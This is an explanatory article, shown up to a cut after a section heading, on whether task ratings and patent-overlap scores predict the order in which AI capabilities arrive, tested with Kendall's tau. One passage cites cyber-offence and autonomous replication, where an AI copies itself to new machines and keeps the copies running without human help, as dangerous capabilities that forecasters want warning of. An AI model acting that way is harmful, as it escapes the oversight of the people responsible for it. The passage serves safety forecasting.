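# Can Task Characteristics Predict the Order in Which AI Capabilities Arrive?

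## What it means to predict the order in which capabilities arrive

Forecasters often predict what AI systems will be able to do next by looking at the tasks before the systems. They rate each task on features that seem to make it easy or hard to automate, such as how repetitive it is or how much originality it needs, and use the ratings to rank the tasks by how soon AI will be able to do them. Economists had sorted tasks into routine and non-routine ones for years, but the first ratings that dealt with AI and covered a whole economy came in 2013. Enough capabilities have arrived since then to check whether the predicted order was correct.

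The best-known of these early forecasts went wrong on writing and software development. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) gave 702 US occupations a probability of computerisation, meaning that computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job. The paper became famous for its estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk, and Fortune (2023) traced much of the current fear of AI's effects on society back to it. Writers and authors received a probability of 0.038 and developers of application software 0.042, which put both in the safest fifth of the list. Restaurant cooks received 0.96. Frey and Osborne wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-probability occupations being computerised relatively soon.

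This implied that cooks would be automated well before writers and programmers. But by 2023, GPT-4 was writing essays and GitHub's Copilot was writing code. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, their reappraisal ten years later, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had placed journalists and software engineers at low risk, and asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon do. Automated cooking, meanwhile, was still new enough to be news in August 2026, when The Straits Times reported in *Beijing's robot noodle restaurant begins trial* that the restaurant had opened with three dishes on the menu and human staff to refill the ingredients.

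Strictly speaking, none of this refutes the 2013 paper, because its probabilities were for entire occupations, and people still work as novelists and software developers. Its predictions look wrong only when applied to individual tasks, and only once someone has defined what counts as AI being able to do a task.

### Tasks, scores and arrivals

The unit of analysis is the task, a concept from labour economics. The economist David Autor, quoted in a review of this literature by the research group Epoch AI, defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. An occupation is a bundle of such tasks. Most researchers take their list of tasks from O\*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, which has profiles of more than 900 occupations and over 19,000 task statements. These are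 about as specific as "monitor system operation to detect potential problems", which is one task of a computer systems engineer. O\*NET's compilers set out to describe jobs rather than to measure how easily a machine could do them, as Frey and Osborne acknowledged when they used it.

An exposure score measures how far AI could do a task or occupation, or how far it could speed it up, and rankings can differ depending on which is measured. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, count a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it. Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could take over every task in the job. Mathematicians come out near the top of the first scale and, at 0.047, near the bottom of the second. Both results can be right, since a mathematician might work twice as fast with a language model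 and still be indispensable. Treating the two rankings as rival forecasts of the same event would therefore overstate how much they disagree.

Arrival, the thing an order is supposed to predict, is the first date on which an AI system meets a stated standard on a task, whether or not anybody then adopts it. Cooking shows how much hangs on the standard:

- If the task is to assemble a bowl from prepared ingredients, it has arrived. PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026) describes a machine that makes 500 burrito bowls, salads and poke bowls an hour, against roughly 30 to 45 for a worker.
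- If the task is to turn out canteen food in bulk, that has arrived as well. In a Beijing canteen that features in CCTV News' *当人工智能遇上人间烟火 解锁AI新“食”尚* (2026), robots wash, cut and fry 500 meals in a little over an hour, with three staff.
- If the task is to cook the full and changing menu of an ordinary restaurant without help, three noodle dishes and a crew to watch the equipment fall well short.

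These reports describe machines at work in 2026, so machines had met the first two standards by then, and possibly earlier.

A standard must also specify whether engineers may redesign the work. Lamplighting disappeared because street lighting changed. As Frey and Osborne point out in their reappraisal, nobody built a robot to climb lampposts. The operator of the Beijing noodle restaurant changed the work less drastically, by building the room around dispensers, a dough press and robotic arms. A forecaster will place cooking late in the order if they picture a robot standing in the cook's place, but may place it quite early if they picture a kitchen designed for machines. Both forecasts could be right, because they are about different tasks.

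### Capability, use, reorganisation, employment

People use the word "automation" for four different events: a system becomes able to do a task, people start using it for that task, firms reorganise around it, and employment changes. CCTV News reported on Zhu Xin, a chef in Nanjing who has been through most of this sequence. Zhu broke his recipes down into oil temperatures, frying times and the order of ingredients, and in a year taught a cooking machine more than 3,000 dishes (capability). At rush hour, his staff now prepare the ingredients and press start (use). Zhu himself has moved from frying to developing new dishes and teaching them to the machine (reorganisation). He is still employed, and says his income has risen by more than a third. One chef's story on state television is not evidence about chefs in general, but it shows that a researcher who looked only at whether Zhu had a job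 would have missed the first three events.

The gaps between these events can be wide. Eloundou and colleagues, whose scores concern capability, state that technical feasibility does not guarantee productivity gains or automation, and that firms usually need slow, costly experiments with new procedures before they benefit from a general-purpose technology. Fortune (2026) reported on a study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, that compared what AI tools could feasibly do with what people used the company's model Claude for at work. In most sectors, actual use was a fraction of what was feasible, though this measure leaves out people's use of other AI products. According to TechInformed's summary, the study also found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25.

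Employment figures are a poor test of a capability forecast. Economists at Anthropic cite a well-known attempt to identify the jobs that firms could move abroad. It marked about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs still showed healthy growth. The attempt was largely wrong as a forecast of employment, but the growth figures hardly bear on whether firms *could* move those jobs. Frey and Osborne likewise wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. Their ranking should be tested against the order in which capabilities arrive. A task may be third in order of arrival and thirtieth in order of use if a regulator blocks its automation or labour is cheap.

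### Judging an order that has no dates

Most exposure scores don't include dates because none of their inputs measures a rate of progress. A rating of how much originality a task needs can be used to predict that AI will be able to do it after another task, but not how many years after. Frey and Osborne wrote of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" and declined to estimate how long any obstacle would last. Eloundou and colleagues also make no prediction about timing. The lack of dates is less of a defect than it sounds, because the order may still hold if progress runs at twice the expected speed, even though every dated forecast would be wrong.

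An order makes a claim about every pair of items in it, namely that this one comes before that one. The natural test is to count the pairs. Kendall's rank correlation, written with the Greek letter tau, does this:

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of tasks, C is the number of pairs the forecast ordered correctly, D is the number it ordered incorrectly, and n(n − 1)/2 is the total number of pairs. A perfect forecast scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

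Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will first transcribe speech, then translate a letter, then summarise a report, then fold laundry, but summarising comes before translating. Four tasks make six pairs, of which the forecaster got five right and one wrong, so tau = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Four of the 24 possible orders have at most one wrong pair, so a random guess would do at least this well one time in six. With ten tasks, a tau near 0.67 would come up by luck less than one time in a hundred, provided the arrivals are separate events. Often they aren't, because a single new language model may be able to summarise, translate and draft letters, which makes those three tasks closer to one test than three.

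A score should also predict the order better than both chance and simple rules. For example, a forecaster needs no rubric or database to predict that AI will be able to do screen-based work before manual work. A score that can't outperform this rule adds nothing to the forecast.

The choice of items can decide the result before anyone computes it. Frey and Osborne's list has more than one row for writing, for programming and for cooking:

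| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Rank (1 = least automatable, 702 = most) |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 123 |
| Software developers, applications | 0.042 | 130 |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | 641 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 526 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 293 |
| Chefs and head cooks | 0.10 | 169 |

If the top three rows represent the three kinds of work, both pairs that include cooks are in the wrong order, because writing and programming arrived before cooking. Tau is then −1 or −0.33, depending on whether writing or programming arrived first. With the bottom three rows, the same two pairs are in the right order, and tau is 1 or 0.33. The failure described at the start of this discussion is real, since the 2013 paper did rank those occupations that way, but three rows picked with hindsight can show almost anything. In a fair test, researchers choose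 the tasks, and the standard for each, before they look at the scores.

Tasks that AI has not yet reached have no arrival date, but each comes later than every task already reached. Their order relative to one another is unknown. If AI has reached six of ten tasks, then 15 of the 45 pairs contain two reached tasks and 24 contain one reached and one unreached task, and all 39 count. The other six pairs contain two unreached tasks and can't be scored yet, so it makes sense to divide C − D by 39 instead of 45.

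Dropping the unreached tasks and using only those with firm dates would discard more than half of the usable pairs in this example. It would also make the forecast look more accurate than it is. If a score ranked a manual job first and machines still could not do that job, the error would not count against the score, because the job would be left out of the test until a machine did it.

### Where the predictions come from, and what rides on them

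Epoch AI sorts the methods into three families. Task-feature methods rate each task, or the abilities it requires, on characteristics that should make it easier or harder for AI. Patent methods measure the overlap in wording between task descriptions and AI patents, on the assumption that inventors patent what machines will soon be able to do. Expert surveys ask AI researchers when a task or occupation will become automatable, and they are the only family that produces explicit dates.

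The methods give different answers. When Epoch AI compared several AI-focused scores across occupations, the closest two shared 8% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.28, and the others were uncorrelated. Some of this is the verbal disagreement described above, since the scores measure different things, but they still cannot all predict the same order of arrival well.

A wrong prediction of the order is an inconvenience for most office work, but it matters more for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm through misuse or loss of control. Examples include cyber-offence and autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains resources, copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running without human help. Defences against these capabilities take time to build, so governments and AI developers would like to know which abilities come before them.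 A trustworthy order would help even without dates. If AI systems can reliably do a harmless task before a dangerous one, success at the harmless task is a signal to have safeguards against the dangerous one in place.

Tau, however, weights all pairs equally, although some matter more than others here. Suppose a forecast of twenty tasks ranks nineteen ordinary ones perfectly but puts cyber-offence last, when in fact it arrives first. Only the 19 pairs involving cyber-offence are wrong, out of 190, so the forecast gets a high score of 0.8 despite misplacing the one task for which people needed a warning.

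## Scoring tasks with rubrics and expert ratings

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, and non-routine tasks, which nobody understands well enough to program. Their examples of non-routine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. They argued that computers would replace people at routine tasks and make them more productive at much non-routine work.

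Ten years later, engineers had automated much of both. With enough examples, a machine learning system could learn a rule that a programmer would otherwise have had to write. Predicting which tasks would be automated next therefore required a new criterion, and the four best-known attempts used different ones.

### Seventy labelled occupations

Frey and Osborne argued that, with enough data, machines could already do almost any task that avoided three obstacles. The first was perception and manipulation, because robots struggled with cluttered rooms and irregular objects, and with recovering after they dropped something. The second was creative intelligence. Frey and Osborne wrote that a program can easily produce novelty, but people can't state what makes a new joke or theory good clearly enough to encode it. The third was social intelligence, which relies on common sense that people find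 hard to put into words.

To turn this into scores, they met a group of machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford. The raters read each occupation's O\*NET job description and task list and judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the tasks, assuming the data existed. They scored an occupation 1 if machines could do every task and 0 if not, while allowing for tasks that an employer could simplify first. They labelled only the 70 occupations they felt surest about.

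Frey and Osborne then picked nine O\*NET variables to stand for the obstacles:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped work spaces.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

For most of these, O\*NET gives the level a job requires, with examples to anchor the scale. For manual dexterity, the examples are screwing in a light bulb (low), packing oranges quickly (medium) and performing open-heart surgery (high). The hand labels were included because O\*NET variables alone had given misleading results before. Earlier researchers had used them to rank jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad, and the ranking put lawyers and judges near the top and data entry keyers near the bottom.

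A classifier, meaning a statistical model that learns to sort items from labelled examples, extended the 70 labels to all 702 occupations. It takes an occupation's nine ratings, written x, and computes a hidden "automatability" value f(x), which a standard curve converts into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

The probability is 0.5 when f is 0 and approaches 1 as f grows. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process instead of deciding in advance how much each rating should count. This method gives similar values of f to occupations with similar ratings, and it can allow one rating to affect f only when another is high.

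The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the other half, repeating this 100 times with different halves. Its area under the curve was 0.894, which means that, given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it assigned the higher probability to the first about 89% of the time. Like Kendall's tau, this measure counts pairs, but it compares the classifier with the researchers' own opinions. A high score means that their labels follow a pattern in the nine ratings, but the labels could still be wrong.

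The classifier is designed to return 0.5 for occupations very different from every labelled example. A probability near 0.5 can therefore mean either that an occupation is moderately automatable or that it resembles nothing the researchers labelled. Anyone who reads the probabilities as a timeline will put both kinds of occupation in the middle.

In the last step, Frey and Osborne classed occupations with an automation probability above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk, then added up the people employed in each group. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of US employment, medium-risk ones for 19% and low-risk ones for 33%. The famous 47% is therefore the share of US workers whose occupations resemble, on nine ratings, the ones a workshop judged fully automatable.

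The paper also predicted that jobs in transport, logistics, office support and factory production would be automated first. Automation would then slow while engineers worked on perception and dexterity, and jobs that depend on creative and social intelligence would come last. Low-risk occupations differed from high-risk ones mostly in their higher creative and social ratings. On average, they scored higher for originality (51 versus 32) but lower for manual dexterity (22 versus 36).

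The paper's scores don't always match its discussion of the technology. According to the text, the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", because algorithms might learn to write programs from large databases of code. Yet application developers were scored among the occupations least likely to be automated.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in 2016 that a single label for an occupation is too crude because people with the same job title do different work. According to Epoch AI, they combined Frey and Osborne's occupation scores with a survey of what individual workers do to estimate how automatable each worker's tasks were. The share of jobs at high risk fell to 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, though Frey and Osborne's figure covers a different population, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Arntz and colleagues used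 the 2013 scores as an input, so they weren't more pessimistic about what machines could do. Their figure was lower mainly because they assessed individual workers' jobs instead of whole occupations, and many people in a job that looks automatable also do something that isn't. Any mistake in the 2013 scores about which abilities machines would acquire first carries over into the new estimates, so this change helps less than it seems to in predicting the order.

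### Suitability for machine learning

Researchers can also score a task by whether it has the properties that make a task easy for a machine to learn. Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell listed such properties in 2017. A suitable task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, has many digital examples, and gives clear feedback on success. It tolerates some error and doesn't change quickly. It doesn't require long chains of reasoning that rely on common sense, a detailed explanation of how the answer was reached, or special dexterity.

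*What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) expanded this list into a rubric of 23 statements. Crowdsourced raters rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5 for each of O\*NET's 2,069 work activities, which are broader than tasks and often common to several occupations. Ten people scored each activity, according to the project's slides, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. The researchers combined the ratings into a "suitability for machine learning" score for each activity, assigned these scores to the matching tasks, and averaged the task scores for each occupation.

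The occupation scores barely differ. They range from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges and mechanical drafters, but the middle half fall between 3.40 and 3.50. Task scores vary more, from 2.38 to 4.48. Some of the narrowing comes from averaging. Task scores have a standard deviation of 0.31 and an occupation has about 20 tasks, so if occupations were random groups of tasks, their average scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.31/√20, or 0.07. The actual standard deviation is 0.11. Real occupations therefore differ only a little more than random groups of tasks would, and ranking them relies on differences of a few hundredths of a point.

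Brynjolfsson and colleagues sensibly concluded from this that machine learning would lead firms to rearrange jobs much more than abolish them. The scores are more useful for studying how jobs might be rearranged than for forecasting the order in which AI capabilities will arrive.

Averaging can also hide an obstacle within a single task. If all 23 statements count equally, changing one from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" lowers the score by only 4/23, or 0.17. A task that is impossible for a system without hands may still score fairly high because it has clear inputs, clear feedback and plenty of data. This may partly explain why morticians and funeral directors rank third highest, at 3.89. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that a companion paper tries "and/or" combinations of the statements, which would let one obstacle rule a task out.

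### From AI applications to human abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started with ten applications in which AI had been making measurable progress, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling. They linked these to the 52 human abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations, from written comprehension to finger dexterity. Epoch AI reports that they made the links themselves for the 2018 version, with advice from computer science PhD students. For the 2021 version, they asked crowd workers how strongly each application was related to each ability.

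The calculation has two steps. The first adds up the links between ability j and the ten applications:

A_j = x_1j + x_2j + … + x_10,j

Here x_ij is the crowd's rating of the link between application i and ability j. The second step takes a weighted average over the abilities that occupation k needs:

Exposure_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

L_jk is the level of ability j that the occupation requires, and I_jk is the ability's importance to the occupation. Both come from O\*NET. Suppose, with invented numbers, that written expression has an A of 6 and manual dexterity an A of 2. A clerk's job needs writing at level 4 with importance 4, and dexterity at level 1 with importance 2, so its exposure is (6 × 16 + 2 × 2)/(16 + 2), or about 5.6. A dishwasher's job needs writing at level 1 with importance 1, and dexterity at level 3 with importance 4, so its exposure is (6 × 1 + 2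 × 12)/(1 + 12), or about 2.3.

If the clerk's letters become harder, raising the level of writing from 4 to 6, exposure rises from 5.6 to 5.7 because the job now relies more on writing, an area where AI is active. The formula measures how much of a job lies in such areas. It has no term for whether AI can do the work well enough yet, so it can't place an easy letter before a hard one, as predicting the order of arrival would require.

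Weighted averages like this have become a standard way to turn scores for small units into scores for occupations. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues, 2024) follows the Felten approach but averages over tasks, weighting each task by its relevance, importance and frequency. Because the rater scores the task itself, two tasks that draw on the same ability can receive different scores.

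### Halving the time

The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues describes a specific machine. Raters had to imagine OpenAI's most powerful language model, able to read and write text, to take in about 2,000 words of context, and to know nothing from the past year unless someone supplied it. The user was a worker of average expertise with a laptop. Halving the time counted only if quality held up, meaning that whoever received the output wouldn't notice or care about the help. For each task, raters chose among these labels:

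- **E0, no exposure:** the time saving falls short of half, or quality suffers.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the model alone can halve the time.
- **E2, exposure through software:** the model alone can't, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that could.

Another label, E3, covered tasks that needed image capabilities, and the researchers merged it into E2. Three scores each count E1 as 1 and differ only in how they count E2. Alpha counts it as 0, beta as a half, and gamma, which the 2023 version writes as zeta, as 1. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

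On the human labels, the average task scores 0.15 on alpha, 0.31 on beta and 0.47 on gamma, so measured exposure is about three times as high on gamma as on alpha. No experiment could settle which measure to use, because the choice depends on how much credit to give software that hasn't been built. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) relabelled the O\*NET tasks with newer models and tried different weights for E2. They found fewer exposed workers on their main index than on the 2023 scores when E2 had a weight of one half, but more when its weight was zero.

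The worked examples in the rubric also shape the result. One assigns the label E1 to computer scientists' use of "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create new technology, on the grounds that a model can learn the theory in training. Frey and Osborne treated the same need for originality as a reason to expect a task to be automated late.

The labels are also coarse. The three averages imply that human raters put about 53% of tasks in E0, 32% in E2 and 15% in E1. Two tasks drawn at random would have about a 41% chance of sharing a label (0.53² + 0.32² + 0.15²), and the score gives no order for such pairs. Most of them consist of two E0 tasks. AI had yet to reach those tasks in 2023, so they were the ones a forecaster most needed to rank.

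### One customer reply under four scores

Suppose a shop clerk drafts a reply to a customer whose parcel has not arrived. The four procedures treat this task very differently.

| Score | What the raters judge | What happens to the customer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whether machines could do every task in an occupation | It gets no score of its own and takes on the probability of the clerk's job |
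| Suitability for machine learning | 23 statements about a shared work activity | It would probably score above average: text in, text out, many stored examples |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Links between AI applications and human abilities | It gets no score of its own, but the abilities it uses, mainly reading and writing, would rate high |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model halves the time | E1 if the clerk supplies the facts, E2 if software has to fetch them |

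Under the first procedure, a reply's place in the predicted order depends on the writer's occupation. Frey and Osborne put paralegals in the high-risk group and lawyers in the low-risk group, so a letter telling a client that a document is late would come near the start of the order if a paralegal drafted it and near the end if a lawyer did.

Under the last, the score depends on how the rater pictures the work. The rubric lists writing text to instructions under E1 and software that suggests live responses to customer service agents under E2. A rater who pictures the clerk pasting in the complaint and the tracking details will choose E1, while one who pictures a system that looks up the parcel will choose E2, which lowers the alpha score from 1 to 0. By 2026 the boundary between E1 and E2 had moved. Mouchel and colleagues ask their raters to imagine an AI agent that can browse the web and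 use ordinary office software with the worker's own access, but can't reach the company's back-end systems. Replying to the complaint is now E1 if the tracking page is on the open web, and may still be E2 if the shop keeps the information in an internal database.

A work activity can also be too broad to rate sensibly. Eloundou and colleagues point out that O\*NET puts the work of online merchants and casino cashiers under the same activity, "execute sales or other financial transactions", although the merchant does it on a computer and the cashier hands over money. Any procedure that rates the activity therefore gives both jobs the same score.

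### What the raters have to imagine

Rating whole occupations hides the tasks inside them, but rating tasks assumes that a job is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues admit that some skills may be missing from such a list, and that one task may depend on another being done first. They write that their analysis would be largely invalid if the breakdown misrepresents how people work. In their main scores, they counted core tasks double but did not otherwise weight tasks by their importance to the job. As a result, barbers received a fairly high exposure score, presumably because a barbershop's paperwork counted for too much relative to the haircuts.

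When raters judge whether a job can be fully automated, the result depends on its hardest part, so an occupation is ranked late even if machines can do nearly everything in it. Judging time saved has the opposite weakness, because a task passes once AI can do its easier half. The rubric gives doctors prescribing allergy medication as an example of E2, though a human must still make the final decision. An E2 label therefore doesn't mean that AI will soon prescribe without a doctor. Mouchel and colleagues reduce the problem by having raters split each task into two to five parts and label the part that takes the most time. This keeps trivial steps from determining the label, but the most time-consuming part need not be the hardest for a machine.

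All four procedures rate technology that existed at the time or that the raters could easily picture. None includes a theory of what comes next, so a forecaster who wants to get an order from the scores has to assume that the tasks furthest from today's systems will arrive last. That assumption fails whenever a new kind of system makes different things easy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that researchers would have to update their rubric as machine learning changed, but people still use old scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes the Eloundou scores as measuring what a language model could feasibly do in early 2023, and notes that later users often leave out the original paper's stated limits. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) had language models rate tasks, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that older models gave scores about 0.1 lower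 on average than their successors.

Some researchers respond to these differences by averaging the scores. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six exposure measures, found that their predictions differed markedly, and averaged four of them with a fifth of their own to give career advice. Averaging cancels some of the raters' random errors, but it mixes answers to different questions, and a high average doesn't correspond to any event a forecaster could later check.

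### When raters disagree

Few people have expert knowledge of both AI and an occupation such as wellhead pumping. Frey and Osborne relied on machine-learning researchers, while the Felten and suitability scores relied on crowd workers. Eloundou and colleagues did some of the rating themselves and also used people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. In addition, they had GPT-4 rate every task. They concede that their human raters were not occupationally diverse and that good labels would need people who do the jobs.

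Humans and GPT-4 each labelled only about one task in seven as E1, meaning that a language model could speed it up on its own. They agreed on whether a task was E1 in 81% of cases, but two raters who assigned that many E1 labels at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their labels, which was 0.22, is a better guide. Together, these figures imply that both chose E1 for roughly 5% of tasks, so GPT-4 picked only about a third of the tasks that humans labelled E1. On gamma, which also counts imagined software, the correlation was much higher, at 0.65.

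Ratings also differ between language models. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 score the same tasks with the Eloundou rubric. According to the summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), only 57% to 73% of the models' labels matched, and their average exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The choice of model even changed the sign of an estimated effect of AI on county employment.

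A single model can also give the same task different labels. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and more than 20% of the labels changed. When they supplied news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace with each task, less than 1.6% of the labels changed. This makes the measurement repeatable, but the labels could still be wrong.

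Disagreement between raters matters more for predicting an order when they rank tasks differently than when one is just more lenient. If a strict rater marks two tasks out of ten as exposed and a lenient one marks the same two plus four others, they disagree on four labels but never put a pair of tasks in opposite orders, because the lenient rater only uses a lower threshold. The wide range of averages that Yin and colleagues found suggests that leniency explains a good part of their result. The comparison between humans and GPT-4 is more worrying for a forecaster, because the two were equally strict but chose mostly different tasks, which put many pairs in opposite orders.

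Newer evidence on rankings is more encouraging. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* reports that models agree substantially on the relative order of tasks but only moderately on the scores themselves. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used a different rubric, which rates how easily reinforcement learning could train a system to do each task, and found that occupation scores from three models correlated at about 0.97. However, that rubric gives a zero to the 44% of tasks that need a body, and the models rarely disagree about which tasks those are, so part of that correlation reflects the simple rule that screen-based work comes before manual work.

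According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin and colleagues call it circular to have language models measure their own reach, and they recommend that researchers who use the models' scores report results from several models. Comparing models will expose a finding that depends on one model's leniency, but detecting an error they all share requires evidence other than the models' opinions.

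## Scoring tasks by their overlap with patents

A patent application must describe what the invention does, and a program can compare that description with O\*NET's task statements. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) used the overlap to calculate an exposure score without asking anyone to rate a task.

### From patent title to occupation score

Webb's method uses verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose, disease", which a program can extract from ordinary text. The same pair can describe both what a machine does and what a worker does. The steps below use an invented patent and invented numbers to show how a patent contributes to an occupation's score.

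1. Choose the AI patents. As Steele and Cruz describe it, Webb defined AI as supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its successes and failures. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* puts the resulting pool at 16,400 patents. Imagine that one of them has the title "Diagnosing diabetes from retinal images with a neural network".
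2. Extract the pairs from the titles. This one yields "diagnose, diabetes". Webb compiled about 8,000 pairs in all.
3. Group the nouns into broader concepts, using a hierarchy of word meanings. Diabetes becomes "disease", so patents on diagnosing diabetes and on diagnosing pneumonia count towards the same pair. Suppose "diagnose, disease" makes up 1.2% of all the pairs in AI patents.
4. Extract pairs from O\*NET's tasks in the same way. If one of a doctor's tasks is to "diagnose illnesses and record findings", it yields "diagnose, disease" and "record, finding". Suppose the second makes up 0.2% of the patent pairs.
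5. Average these percentages to score the task: (1.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.7.
6. Average the task scores for the occupation, giving more weight to tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the job. If the doctor also orders tests (0.1) and explains treatments (0), and the three tasks have weights of 5, 3 and 4, the occupation scores (5 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0)/12, or about 0.32.

Real occupations average 0.42 on this scale, and the highest scores 1.49. A score of 0.42 means that a typical activity in the job accounts for 0.42% of the activities in AI patent titles. The score measures how much inventing is related to the work, not how much of the job AI can do.

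To predict the order of arrival from patent overlap, a forecaster has to assume that AI will first be able to do the tasks with the most patents. That is plausible but far from certain. Inventors may file many patents on a problem because it is lucrative or because earlier attempts didn't work well. Also, one good invention is enough for a capability to arrive.

Steele and Cruz list wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians as Webb's two most exposed occupations. His scores are high for physical and scientific jobs and relatively low elsewhere. The scores agree little with other measures. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between Webb's scores and those that Felten, Raj and Seamans built from AI applications and human abilities.

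### The check against robots and software

Only the first step of the procedure refers to AI, so Webb could repeat the procedure with patents on software and on industrial robots and compare those scores with what had already happened to jobs. He found that employment and wages had fallen over the relevant periods in occupations with high exposure to either technology. He then used the estimated relationships to predict the effects of AI.

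Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, repeated the check but matched patents to tasks differently. Following Webb, they counted a patent as a robot patent if it contained "robot" or "manipulat", unless it belonged to medicine or to physical and chemical processes. They counted a patent as a software patent if it contained "software", "computer" or "program" and did not mention hardware such as semiconductors.

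Septiandri and colleagues used US census data from 1980 to 2010 to compare occupations at the 25th percentile of exposure with those at the 75th. After adjustments for industry, education, wages and how easily firms could move the work abroad, employment in the occupations more exposed to robots fell by about 9% relative to the others, and wages by 2%. For software, the figures were 10% and 4%. Webb had found larger declines, which they attribute to false matches in his method.

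The link between robot exposure and falling employment depends on the adjustment for education. Without it, the more exposed occupations gained about 18% in employment. In these data, occupations with better-educated workers shrank more and were less exposed to robots, which hid the decline associated with exposure. The adjustment may well be right, but someone who ranked manufacturing occupations by robot exposure alone would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

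Adding the exposure score to the other variables also raised the share of variation explained by only about a tenth of a percentage point in each of the four comparisons (robots and software, employment and wages). A link that weak can be real, and even statistically significant with thousands of observations, but it is of little use for ranking occupations. Even a strong link would be evidence about employment rather than capability.

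### Matching by meaning

Matching word pairs produces some odd results. Septiandri and colleagues report that Webb's method put elevator installers among the occupations most exposed to AI, and that Webb recognised this as a false positive. A word-matching program can't distinguish a data bank from a bank that lends money. It also misses patents that describe a task in different words.

Their alternative compares whole descriptions. They started with 74,875 AI patents that the US patent office granted between 2015 and 2022, and kept the 24,758 that were centrally about AI. A language model converted the title and abstract of each patent into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and did the same for 17,879 O\*NET tasks. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The score for task t is its similarity to the closest patent p:

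a_t = max over p of sim(t, p)

A task counts as "impacted" if its score is above the 90th percentile of all tasks, and an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are impacted. Cardiovascular technologists have the highest score, 0.64, with 16 of their 25 tasks impacted. Elevator installers have one impacted task out of 20, which is locating faults in brakes, motors and control systems.

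| | Webb | Septiandri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patent text | Titles | Titles and abstracts |
| What counts as a match | The same verb with the same group of nouns | A similar overall meaning |
| Task score | How common the task's pairs are among AI patents | Whether the single closest patent passes a cut-off |
| Occupation score | Weighted average over tasks | Share of tasks, all counted equally |

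The third row is an improvement for predicting arrival, because a task no longer has to match many patents to score high. Counting all tasks equally, as in the last row, makes the measure worse because it probably overstates how much of a job the patents affect. RAND (2023) found that the tasks workers do less often have the highest exposure to technology patents in general.

After cardiovascular technologists, the most exposed occupations are sound engineering technicians, nuclear medicine technologists, air traffic controllers and MRI technologists. Pile driver operators come last, and the bottom 20 also include short-order cooks, insurance underwriters and proofreaders. Septiandri and colleagues found no AI patents that automated the manual tasks of cooks, waiters and dishwashers, which is one of the clearest disagreements with earlier work. Frey and Osborne had put these workers at high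 risk, and Webb's scores were high for non-routine manual work in general.

### Shared words without shared work

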